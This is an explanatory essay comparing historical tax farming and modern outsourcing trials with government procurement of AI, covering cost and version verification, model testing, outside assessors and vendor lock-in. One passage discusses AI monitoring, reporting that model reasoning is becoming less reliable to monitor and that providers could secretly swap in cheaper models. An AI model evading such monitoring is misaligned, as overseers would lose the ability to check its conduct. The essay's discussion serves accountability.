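The revolutionaries abolished the General Farms in 1790. They could do so partly because they had another source of money in the Church's lands, which they confiscated and used to back a new paper currency. They also abolished the salt tax and the internal customs, so there is no simple way to compare revenue before and after. The economic historian Eli Heckscher believed that they moved quickly because Colbert and his successors had already drawn up the plans. If so, the old monarchy had built some capacity, but only a government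 willing to break with the General Farms could use it.

### Rome, Holland and the Ottoman Empire

Augustus began with the records and left some of the collecting to tax farmers. His censuses let officials check a tax demand against a list of people and property, so it mattered less who employed the collector. He also had no debt like the General Farms' notes to pay off. Abuses fell under his reforms, but that does not show that revenue rose.

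Riots in 1748 forced the province of Holland to take tax collection back from private tax farmers. Two of the usual obstacles were missing. Dismissing the farmers did not cut off the province's credit, and no single company had a monopoly on the staff or the figures, because the farms were small and short-term. Revenue is a poor test of whether the change succeeded, since Holland acted to restore order rather than to raise more money.

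The Ottoman government had neither of these advantages. In 1839 it announced that it would end tax farming, and the next year it began sending salaried collectors to the provinces. Revenue fell short, and within about two years the government had returned to tax farming. The usual explanation is that it had too few trained officials, and that the local notables and former tax farmers who knew what each district could pay had little reason to help.

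England's commissioners inherited a working customs service from a single syndicate. In the Ottoman Empire, knowledge of how to collect taxes was scattered among the thousands of financiers and smaller tax farmers whom Balla and Johnson describe, so the new collectors had no comparable organisation to take over.

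## What modern trials of private tax work found

The English customs accounts cover tax farmers and salaried officials in different years, when trade and war also differed. A fairer test would assign the same work at random to officials and private firms over the same period. The Indian city of Chennai ran such a test in 2023. The United States has hired private firms to pursue unpaid taxes three times since 1996, without random assignment but with detailed audits. None of these contractors were tax farmers in the strict sense, because they worked for fees or commissions and taxpayers paid the government directly.

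### What a contract leaves out

Economists who study outsourcing often start from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny 1997). In its model, a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a public employee both to improve quality and to cut costs. But no contract can describe every aspect of quality, and the contractor cuts costs too far because it ignores the damage to any quality the contract leaves out. The paper's main application is prisons, where a firm can save money by hiring cheaper guards and a contract can't easily specify how guards should treat prisoners.

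The same problem can arise when a city pays a firm to measure houses for tax. Suppose a thorough inspection costs the firm 150 rupees and uncovers 6,000 rupees of untaxed value, while a quick one costs 100 and uncovers 4,000. With a fixed fee, the firm saves 50 rupees by hurrying, and the city misses 2,000 rupees of untaxed value. The city could instead pay the firm a share of the untaxed value it finds. At 4.8 percent, the extra 2,000 would earn the firm 96 rupees, more than the 50 it saves by hurrying. This works only for results the city can measure, so it would not make the firm treat owners fairly.

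### The Chennai experiment

Chennai tested both kinds of payment. A drone survey had suggested that hundreds of thousands of the city's properties were undervalued, and the city had too few inspectors to check them all quickly. The tax depends on floor area and use, with a higher rate for commercial space, so checking a property meant entering the building, measuring it and recording how it was used.

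The city randomly divided its 199 wards about equally among its own inspectors and three private firms (Duflo, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of Government Outsourcing*). Two firms received a fixed fee of 224 rupees per property, and the third received 50 rupees plus 4.8 percent of the added tax. Within each ward, the researchers randomly chose 40 percent of the street segments for reassessment in three waves and left the rest as a control group. Work began in April 2023, and only the first wave had started when the city stopped the programme on 3 June.

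| | City inspectors | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assigned properties reassessed | 47% | 38% |
| Rise in assessed tax per reassessed property | 84% (6,014 rupees) | 54% (3,849 rupees) |
| Rise in tax collected per reassessed property | 69% | 37% |
| Time spent measuring each property | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Cost to the city per property | 285 rupees | 230 rupees |

Neither group finished its list, so the researchers estimated the effect on the properties that were reassessed. Assigning a street to the inspectors raised the average assessed tax by 2,835 rupees across all the properties on it. The inspectors reached only 47 percent of the properties, so the effect on each one they reached was 2,835 ÷ 0.47, or roughly 6,000 rupees. For the firms, the same calculation gives 1,451 ÷ 0.38, or about 3,800 rupees. The extra tax the city collected from each property was 87 percent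 higher when its own inspectors had done the work.

The inspectors tended to visit larger properties, but this explains at most 4 percent of the difference. They were not overcharging either. The researchers sent their own surveyors to remeasure 1,499 properties and found that both the inspectors and the firms had undervalued properties on average. The firms' errors were 14 percentage points larger than the inspectors', with each error measured as a percentage of the average of the official and independent valuations. For example, an official figure of 900 against an independent one of 1,100 is an error of 20 percent.

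Much of the difference came from complicated buildings. The inspectors found about 20 percent more commercial space than the records showed, while the firms found no more than in the control group. The two groups did about equally well on the smallest properties, but the inspectors' advantage grew with larger tax bills. This probably made the firms look better than they would have otherwise, because the city excluded large apartment buildings, which it thought were too complex for them.

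Duflo and colleagues also report that the inspectors completed 25 percent more properties in 449 working days than the firms did in 808. That comparison is doubtful because the firms had about three-quarters of the wards, so the 25 percent must refer to the share of each group's list that was completed (47 percent for the inspectors and 38 percent for the firms). If the wards were of similar size, the firms reassessed about 2.4 times as many properties in 1.8 times as many days. They would then have spent less time on each property than the inspectors, which fits their shorter measuring times. The amount the firms missed is stronger evidence against them.

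### Why the firms found less

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues reject local knowledge as a main cause of the difference between the inspectors and the firms, although they had listed "deeper local knowledge" among the inspectors' advantages in a November 2025 version. They tested this explanation with the drone survey, which neither group had seen. Properties that the survey marked as unusually undervalued produced more tax when reassessed, but the inspectors were no more likely than the firms to pick them. The firms' staff had more trouble finding addresses, but three-quarters of them used GPS.

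This test covers only knowledge of which buildings to visit. An inspector may also know from experience that a closed door on the second floor could hide a workshop, and the paper counts that as skill.

The researchers also reject weak incentives as the reason the firms did worse than the inspectors. The firm paid a share of the added tax did not do significantly better, in statistical terms, than the two paid fixed fees. If it had matched the inspectors, it would have earned about 339 rupees per property, 44 percent more than the 235 it did earn. The added tax was easy to measure and the contract paid for it, so Hart and colleagues' argument about unmeasured quality cannot fully explain the result.

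But the evidence on incentives is weak, because only one firm had the incentive contract and its effect can't be separated from the firm's own strengths and weaknesses. Most of that firm's surveyors were also paid a flat 50 to 100 rupees per property, which gave them a reason to hurry. The experiment shows that paying a company a modest share made little difference when the company did not pass it on to its staff.

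Duflo and colleagues put more weight on how the city hired the firms. Twenty-three firms came to the information meetings, but only four qualified firms bid. They asked for 225, 960, 975 and 1,000 rupees per property for the fixed-fee contract. The city then told the others to match the lowest bid. Two of them accepted 224 rupees, less than a quarter of their original bids, and one withdrew. The lowest bidder took the incentive contract.

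In the tax-farm auctions described earlier, the runner-up's bid set the price. The same rule here would have paid the cheapest firm about 960 rupees. Even at that price, work as good as the inspectors' would have left the city about 5,050 rupees of the first year's added tax, rather than the 3,625 left from the fixed fee and the firms' actual results. Nobody knows whether a higher fee would have bought better work, but the low fixed fee left little money for skilled staff. The firms' surveyors averaged 1.4 years' experience, against the inspectors' 11, and 43 percent had no college degree, compared with 15 percent of the inspectors.

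The last explanation is that the firms' surveyors had less authority with owners than inspectors did. The city gave the surveyors identity cards, official letters, and caps and jackets with its logo, though not all of them received everything. Owners still refused them entry at 19 percent of properties, compared with 15 percent for inspectors. After a refusal, inspectors went back twice on average, while the firms' surveyors went back 0.59 times. Owners were also much more likely to ask the firms' surveyors than inspectors to change the recorded area.

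Duflo and colleagues conclude that governments should be wary of outsourcing tasks that require authority over citizens. That may be right, and the gap of four percentage points in refusals helps explain why the firms finished less of their list. But it does not explain why they found less floor space in the buildings they entered. Differences in skill and care seem a better explanation, unless the surveyors often gave in to owners' requests, which the researchers could not check.

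### How far the Chennai results reach

The trial lasted eight weeks in one city, and the three firms might have improved with practice. It also offers little evidence on extortion, the main complaint against tax farmers. The researchers asked 191 taxpayers about bribes, and about 9 percent had heard of anyone paying one. But most of these taxpayers were on the firms' lists, and the city did not allow a larger survey, so the researchers could not compare the honesty of the two groups of collectors.

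The city stopped all reassessment, by inspectors as well as firms, after taxpayers complained and with an election approaching. It then paid the firms 16 months late. Several firms that had not bid had worried about this kind of delay.

Inspectors and firms both brought in far more than they cost. Even if the higher assessments lasted only a year, the city would gain about 5,758 rupees after costs from each reassessment by an inspector and 3,749 from each one by a firm. A city with too few inspectors would therefore do better to hire firms than to leave properties without a reassessment. Duflo and colleagues calculate that giving the cheaper half of the properties to firms and the rest to inspectors would raise 7 percent more than dividing them at random.

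### Private debt collectors in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses private agencies to collect debts it has decided not to pursue itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internal Revenue Service's Private Tax Debt Collection Program* (2024) gives the results of the first two attempts at private collection. The figures for the third come from *Fiscal Year 2025 Biannual Independent Assessment of Private Collection Agency Performance* (2024), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

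| Programme | Collected | Cost | Cost per dollar collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 to January 1997 | $3.1 million | $21.1 million | $6.81 |
| 2006 to 2009 | $82.5 million | $82.9 million | $1.00 |
| April 2017 to March 2024 | $2,448 million | $789 million | $0.32 |

The costs are not strictly comparable. The first, unlike the second, includes an estimate of what the government lost by using its resources this way. The third may be too low, judging by TIGTA's 2022 audit, *The IRS Private Debt Collection Program Has Not Effectively Reported All Program Costs*. Still, the improvement is too large for accounting differences to explain.

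The current programme also lost money at first. In fiscal year 2017 it cost $20 million and recovered $6.7 million, according to Business Insider's *The IRS just blew millions of dollars on a project*. The IRS had shut down the first programme after a year with similar results. Early losses partly reflect the cost of setting up, so a short trial, such as Chennai's eight weeks, can make outsourcing look worse than it would later be.

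The debts the agencies received also became more recent, averaging more than five years old in TIGTA's 2021 review and just over three in its latest. Under the current contracts, 8.5 percent of taxpayers with debts up to three years old made a payment, compared with 2.2 percent of those with older debts. But people with recent debts may be more likely to pay even without a call from a collector. The IRS has no control group like Chennai's untouched streets, so nobody can say how much of the $2.4 billion would have gone unpaid without the agencies.

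The recovery rate, 3.8 percent of the $64.9 billion assigned, is also a poor measure of the agencies' skill, because the IRS uses statistical models to identify the debts most likely to be collectable and keeps those for its own staff. The nearest thing to a fair comparison is a 2009 study by the IRS and an independent reviewer, which found that IRS employees were more cost-effective than the agencies on the same kinds of cases. The IRS ended the second programme that year. It also said its employees had more flexibility in resolving cases, especially for people in financial difficulty. The IRS can accept less than the full debt, while the agencies' job was to find debtors and arrange payment.

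In practice, the alternative to a private collector may be no collector. The IRS lost about 27 percent of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Private agencies also collect little compared with the IRS. They brought in about $540 million a year under the second set of contracts, less than 1 percent of the 2025 enforcement revenue reported in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

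The law lets the IRS pay the agencies up to a quarter of what they collect, so this is a share contract. Difficulty verifying receipts used to be the obstacle to such contracts, but the IRS can verify them easily because taxpayers pay it directly.

The IRS may keep up to another quarter of what the private agencies collect to hire its own collection staff. In fiscal year 2023 those employees collected more than $566 million, about as much as the agencies did in a typical recent year, though from different cases. This is a modern example of contracting that pays for state capacity, and it happened because Congress wrote it into the law. Even so, *Private Debt Collection Program* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the fund for this hiring had grown to more than $160 million without clear goals for using it.

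The IRS has also been able to change contractors. When two firms' contracts ended in September 2021, it took back 1,255,541 accounts, the Taxpayer Advocate Service reports. The IRS assigned no new accounts for almost nine months while it negotiated the next contracts. But it had kept the taxpayers' records and direct access to their payments, neither of which the French crown had when it tried to dismiss the General Farms.

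The IRS ended the programme in 2009, but it could not do so now because Congress made private collection compulsory in 2015. The IRS still tells taxpayers that the law requires it, in guidance updated in February 2026.

### Who the agencies pursued

Critics of the current programme object mainly that it sends collectors after poor people. Shortly before Congress passed the 2015 law, the IRS looked at which accounts it would have to hand over. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, reports that 79 percent of those accounts belonged to people with incomes at or below 250 percent of the federal poverty level. In 2018 TIGTA found signs of low income on 54 percent of the accounts that agencies had received.

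A 2019 law then barred the IRS from assigning debts owed by people who have incomes up to 200 percent of the poverty level or live mainly on certain disability benefits. The rule took effect in 2021 and, with the other exclusions, keeps more than a million people of limited means out of the programme, according to GAO. But The Tax Adviser reports that TIGTA's 2022 review found 14,141 low-income taxpayers whose accounts the IRS should have recalled. By the December 2024 review, the estimate had fallen to 5,445. The IRS disputes that it must keep checking the incomes of people whose debts it assigned before the rule took effect.

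The agencies did well on the published measures of their conduct. TIGTA listened to 100 recorded calls and scored the agencies 97.8 percent for accuracy, and about 97 percent of callers who took a satisfaction survey were satisfied. Neither measure shows whether people could afford what they agreed to pay. Financial Planning's *Taxpayers defaulted on over half of payment arrangements with private debt collectors* reflects that worry. It also reports the industry's reply that its payment plans are flexible and recover money the government had written off as uncollectable. A collector can be polite and accurate while talking someone into an unaffordable plan, and a commission on payments gives the agency little reason to refuse one. This is close to the problem Hart and colleagues described.

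### Which findings apply to AI

Some of the Chennai results depend on the surveyors being human. The firms hired inexperienced surveyors, who measured quickly and often gave up after a refusal. An AI provider does not recruit a new workforce for every contract, and its software does not lose motivation, so the gaps in education, experience and persistence are poor guides to how well an AI system would assess a tax return. An AI provider can still cut costs in ways a contract fails to prevent, such as by using a cheaper model or less computing time on each case. Hart and colleagues' argument applies to those savings much as it does to savings from hiring cheap prison guards.

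The findings about procurement should carry over to AI more easily, because the faults were the buyer's. An agency that makes every bidder match the lowest price, leaves important terms unclear and pays late is likely to put off good software firms too. In Chennai, the firms that bid were larger on average than those that did not, and were more likely to have won government work before. There were only four bidders, so this is only a hint that bad procurement favours firms that can withstand it. If the same happens with AI, agencies will have fewer providers to choose from.

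Legal authority matters more for some AI tasks than for others. Software that ranks tax returns for audit does not need access to anyone's premises, and an official with legal powers can act on the result. An AI agent that negotiates with debtors would be more like the American collectors. It could only ask for payment or offer a payment plan, unless the law allowed it to settle a debt for less. Neither country tested whether people would resist software more than they resisted a contractor's employee.

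Chennai could learn what its contractors were missing because its own inspectors did the same work in other wards. A tax office that gave all its assessments to an AI system would lose that comparison unless it kept a random sample of cases for its own staff.

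## What governments can and cannot check in the AI they buy

A tax office that keeps a random sample of cases for its own staff can find out how often an AI system gets such cases wrong. The office may still not know what the system costs to run, why it flagged a particular taxpayer, or whether the provider has altered it since the contract began. The provider could hand over some of this information, but the rest may not exist until someone runs a test.

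| What the buyer may not know | Who knows | How the buyer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the system costs to run | The provider | Rival bids, an audit, or running an open-weight model itself |
| How well it performs on the agency's own cases | Often nobody, until someone tests it | Tests on past cases with known correct answers |
| Why it reached a decision | Possibly nobody, though the provider can investigate more deeply | Records of each case, and reruns with one fact changed |
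| What changes between versions | The provider | A duty to give notice, repeated tests, or cryptographic proof |

American states seem to ask for little of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* analyses more than a thousand AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3 percent deal with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one well-written clause could give an agency all the access it needs. But some of these contracts run for a decade or more, so an agency that leaves out a provision may have to wait years to add it.

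### Running costs and changes of version

An agency buying AI sees the provider's price but not what the provider spends on chips and electricity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company cannot publish, because they are commercially sensitive. Rival bids can give the agency a fair price without revealing anyone's costs, as auctions did for tax farms. A trial offer is less useful for judging whether a price is fair. US agencies could at first use USAi, the federal government's shared AI platform, for free, but by early 2026 its website said that the trial had ended and rates would follow.

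An agency with a cost-based contract can ask to see the contractor's accounts. But if the contractor rents its model from an AI provider, those accounts show only what the provider charged, not the provider's own costs.

The agency can run an open-weight model to check a provider's price independently. In an invented example, a rented machine costs $20 an hour and drafts 2,000 letters in that time, so each letter costs one cent. A provider that charges five cents for letters of the same quality would need to justify the difference. The comparison works only if the agency has also measured quality, because a better model may be worth the higher price.

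Version changes are harder to spot. A provider could replace a model, or send some requests to a cheaper one, and the replies might look just as competent. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot check whether a reply came from the model the developer claims. A contract can require the provider to announce every change, but the agency has to trust the provider to do so.

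Cryptography may eventually offer a better check. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the model's weights (its trained parameters). For each reply, the provider can then produce a proof that the reply came from the model with that fingerprint. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Anthropic and several outside collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a buyer needs about 17 seconds to check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computing as producing the reply, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. This is still an advance on existing proof systems,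 which needed hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve processes 1,024 tokens in about nine seconds on one chip.

An agency could ask for proofs of only one reply in a thousand, chosen after the provider had answered. At 72 times the normal cost of a reply, each proof would be expensive, but together they would add only about 7 percent to the computing bill. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for one reply in a hundred, 300 random checks would catch it about 95 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The agency would reach 300 checks after 300,000 replies.

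FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the running code exactly matches the protocol they proved correct. Even a perfect proof would identify only the model, so the provider could still change the filters or search tools around it. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these problems, because the model changes only when the agency changes it.

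### What the provider may not know either

France's General Farmers knew how much tax they had collected. Neither they nor the minister could predict the next year's trade, but a minister with full access to their books would have had a good idea of what the lease was worth.

A government could demand equivalent records from an AI provider, covering its running costs and version changes. But the provider has no record that shows how its model will handle a particular city's housing claims, which the provider may never have seen. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. So even if a provider disclosed everything it knows, the agency could still be unsure how the model it bought will behave.

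Disclosure about training data has the same limit. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits the company with explaining where its data came from, including public web pages, third parties and users who had opted in. This helps with questions about privacy or copyright, but an official cannot use it to tell whether the model will misread a payslip.

It is also hard to establish why a model reached a decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it. As of late 2026, this reasoning is useful evidence but too unreliable to be the only check. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

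An agency can check whether a fact affected a decision by rerunning the case with only that fact changed, rather than relying on the model's own explanation. If the answers vary, it can repeat the test several times. If the system flags a claimant at one address but clears the same claimant at another, the address affected the result, whatever explanation the system gave. This method will not uncover every influence on the decision, and it works only if the agency has kept the original inputs and can still use the same version of the system.

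The agency could also give the model a smaller job, such as reading a claimant's income from a document, and then apply fixed rules to decide whether the claimant qualifies. An official could point to the rule and the figure used, and the claimant could dispute either one. The model might still misread the document, but a person can check the figure against it.

### When the Post Office trusted its supplier's figures

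The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when officials act on figures they cannot explain. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional software rather than AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted.

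Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

Subpostmasters could see that an account did not balance but usually could not find out why. The Post Office's investigators had to ask Fujitsu for detailed transaction records, and the contract limited how many requests they could make each year without paying extra. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

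Fujitsu resembled a tax farmer more than an AI provider does, because its staff kept records of known faults. Disclosing those records earlier would probably have prevented many convictions. But the inquiry found that some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the figures were accurate. A right to inspect a supplier's records therefore helps little if the agency does not want to find errors.

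### Outside assessors

A government that lacks the expertise to inspect a system can rely on an outside assessor, but someone has to pay the assessor and give it access to the system. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services, the supplier hires and pays the firm that assesses it. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) presents the government's experience with cloud computing as a warning to agencies now adopting AI.

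The most detailed evidence comes from ProPublica's investigation of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially because it knew they might not want to criticise a client in an official report. Kratos says it stands by its assessment.

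FedRAMP's reviewers did not do much better. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted on its way between servers, and agreed to start with email alone. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail but that Microsoft never did. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had set no standard for the diagrams. In late 2024, after nearly five years, FedRAMP approved the service, largely because so many agencies were already using it, and attached a warning to buyers.

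Conflicts of interest explain only part of this. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map how its products fitted together. If so, a better-paid or more independent assessor might have reported the problem sooner but would not have found a complete set of diagrams.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked under different terms. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on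 well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers cannot fully check how METR reached this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

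METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that reads these reports learns more than it would from Anthropic alone, but it still has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that the government cannot see. METR also depends on AI companies for access, and a company that disliked its conclusions could presumably refuse the next request.

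METR was studying the pace of AI research, so its findings are little help in judging whether a fraud detector works. The terms of access matter more to a public buyer. A government can make inspection a condition of purchase, choose the assessor and pay the fee itself. The researchers in Chennai had this kind of independence when they sent their own surveyors to remeasure buildings.

### Giving several models the same cases

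An agency can test five AI models on identical copies of 1,000 old cases in an afternoon. Rulers could not compare tax farmers this way, because no port could be leased to five of them in the same year to see who collected the most. Even in Chennai, the inspectors and the firms worked in different wards, so they did not handle the same cases.

Running the models costs little. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens and 5,000 tokens per case, 1,000 cases cost $25 per model, or $125 for all five. Producing the correct answers costs much more, because if an experienced official needs half an hour to settle each case, the answer key takes 500 hours of work. The agency can reuse the key for later models and versions.

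A test of this size can distinguish between models that are fairly close in accuracy. In a hypothetical result, model A gets 920 cases right and model B gets 900. Only A is right on 60 cases, and only B is right on 40. If the two were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 10 (the square root of the 100 cases on which they differ), so a gap of 20 is reasonable evidence that A is better.

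Rare errors are a bigger problem because tests can miss them. A model that makes serious mistakes in 3 of every 1,000 cases has about a 5 percent chance of making none in a 1,000-case test. Over a million decisions, it would make about 3,000.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, built USAi partly to help agencies compare AI models. FedTech (2025) describes a console that measures models' performance, safety and suitability for an agency's uses, and GSA (2025) says that agencies can evaluate tools from different vendors side by side. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said that agencies could also test models for bias and had an "obligation" to vet them (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*).

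In March 2026 GSA began working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on clearer and more consistent tests, which suggests the existing ones needed improvement. Little public evidence shows what agencies have learned from USAi, such as which model sorts benefit claims best or whether a poor result ever stopped a purchase.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same held for routine casework, an agency could run its own model and be only a few months behind the leading closed ones. That shouldn't be assumed, but an agency with an answer key could test it cheaply.

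Comparison also has limits. Models trained on similar material may all misread the same form, and an agency could then mistake their agreement for accuracy. Old case files work better for testing software that sorts claims than for testing an agent, because they don't show how a claimant would have answered the agent's questions. The agency also has to keep some test cases secret, because a provider can tune its model to any that leak.

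The answer key also depends on officials who still know how to decide a case. They can update it when the law changes, but only if the agency keeps giving them cases to decide.

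## How governments come to depend on an AI provider

An agency that finds a better AI model may still keep the one it has because its files are in the current provider's system, its staff know only that product, or its contract has years to run. The French crown stayed with the General Farms largely because nobody else could both collect the taxes and lend it money. AI providers usually have several rivals, so an agency depends on one mainly because switching is difficult.

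### Low opening prices

Suppose two providers would each spend 100 a year to serve an agency for two years, and switching providers after the first year would cost the agency 60 in retraining and conversion work. In the second year, a rival offers the service for 100. Switching would cost the agency 160 in total, so its current provider can charge almost that much. If both providers expect this, they will compete for the agency at the start by cutting the first year's price to 40. The agency then pays about 200 over the two years, which is what the service costs to provide.

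An opening price below cost can therefore be a fair bargain. It resembles a tax farmer's advance in that the state benefits early and pays later. The agency loses if it becomes more dependent than anyone expected. If a year of use raises the switching cost to 90, the provider can raise the second-year price to almost 190 and the total to 230. The agency can avoid this by agreeing on the second-year price before it signs, or by keeping the switching cost low.

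US agencies received offers of this kind in 2025 through OneGov, a programme in which GSA, the federal purchasing agency, negotiates prices for the whole government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered their AI assistants for a dollar or less. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, which gave about 3.4 million people access to the tools, whether or not they used them.

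The offers were due to expire at the end of September 2026.

| Provider | Opening price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half off usage prices from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | One-month extension, then 40 percent off usage prices |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, warned in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." The new terms are better than her warning implied. OpenAI requires no minimum spending and has waived a fee of $15 per user per month (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's new offer has no minimum purchase either. Google's second extension kept the old price for another three and a half months (Will 2026, *Google again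 extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Competition among the three firms probably helped.

But agencies that used to pay a dollar now pay for every token. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff who each use 50,000 tokens a day for 220 days a year, at an invented list price of $5 per million tokens. The annual bill is $550,000 before the discount and $275,000 after it. If the staff start using agents and use ten times as many tokens, the discounted bill rises to $2.75 million. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict. A few heavy users can also account for much of the bill.

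A percentage discount also lets the provider set the list price. The OpenAI agreement includes most-favoured pricing protections, a one-year checkpoint and a duty to report data on use and savings to GSA, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Most-favoured pricing normally means a customer pays no more than others buying on similar terms, so it would not stop OpenAI from raising everyone's prices.

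GSA (2026) says the AI agreements saved $1.4 billion across roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. If GSA measured this against list prices, which its announcement does not specify, the saving is also a rough upper estimate of how much more agencies would have paid without the promotions, since some would have bought less.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, warns officials about suppliers who bid below cost, hoping to recover the money through later contracts. The usual remedy is to agree on later prices at the start, which the dollar offers did not do. Google's reseller, for instance, told agencies only that they would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's new agreement at least fixes the discount for 27 months. It took effect only in October, so it is too early to know how much agencies will spend or whether they will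 cut back.

Microsoft's earlier offer to the government was worse for competition. Dudley writes that after cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the company pledged $150 million in technical services in 2021 and gave government customers a free security upgrade. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because replacing the installed products would be difficult and expensive. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request.

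The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. Microsoft's upgrade extended software that agencies already relied on, and the company's consultants helped them install it. A chatbot that officials open in a browser is easier to replace, and agencies could take all three of the dollar offers at once. An AI agent connected to an agency's records and security systems would be closer to the Microsoft case.

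### Data and working habits

People also get used to a product. Tillipman argues that the dollar deals may not have technically tied agencies to one product, but that staff habits already have much the same effect. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account. Officials who have spent a year saving projects and refining instructions in one assistant have to start again if they switch to another.

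If an agency withdraws an AI tool, some staff may keep using it through private accounts. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, though the study did not test what happens when an agency withdraws an approved tool.

Workflows that run without much human attention take more effort to move to another provider. An agency might have 40 of them, each with instructions written for a particular model and connections to its own databases. If an employee needs two weeks to convert and retest each one, changing provider takes 80 weeks of work. A good set of test cases helps the agency find a model's errors, and also makes the model easier to replace because retesting is faster.

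The main US measure against lock-in is M-25-22, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It tells agencies buying AI to seek data and models they can move elsewhere, clear pricing, and help with transferring knowledge. GSA still cited the memo when it announced the OpenAI agreement in September 2026.

GSA tried to turn some of these aims into a standard contract clause. The first draft, published in March 2026, called for open, standard data formats and interfaces, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Contractors would also have had to give 30 days' written notice before adding or materially changing a service provider (Holland & Knight, 2026). Common formats would make an AI provider easier to replace, much as more uniform taxes would have made the General Farms easier to replace.

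The same draft would have banned foreign AI systems and components from the contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes the idea of "American AI Systems" from M-25-22. Whatever the security case for such a ban, it undermines the accompanying portability rules by leaving an agency with fewer providers to move to.

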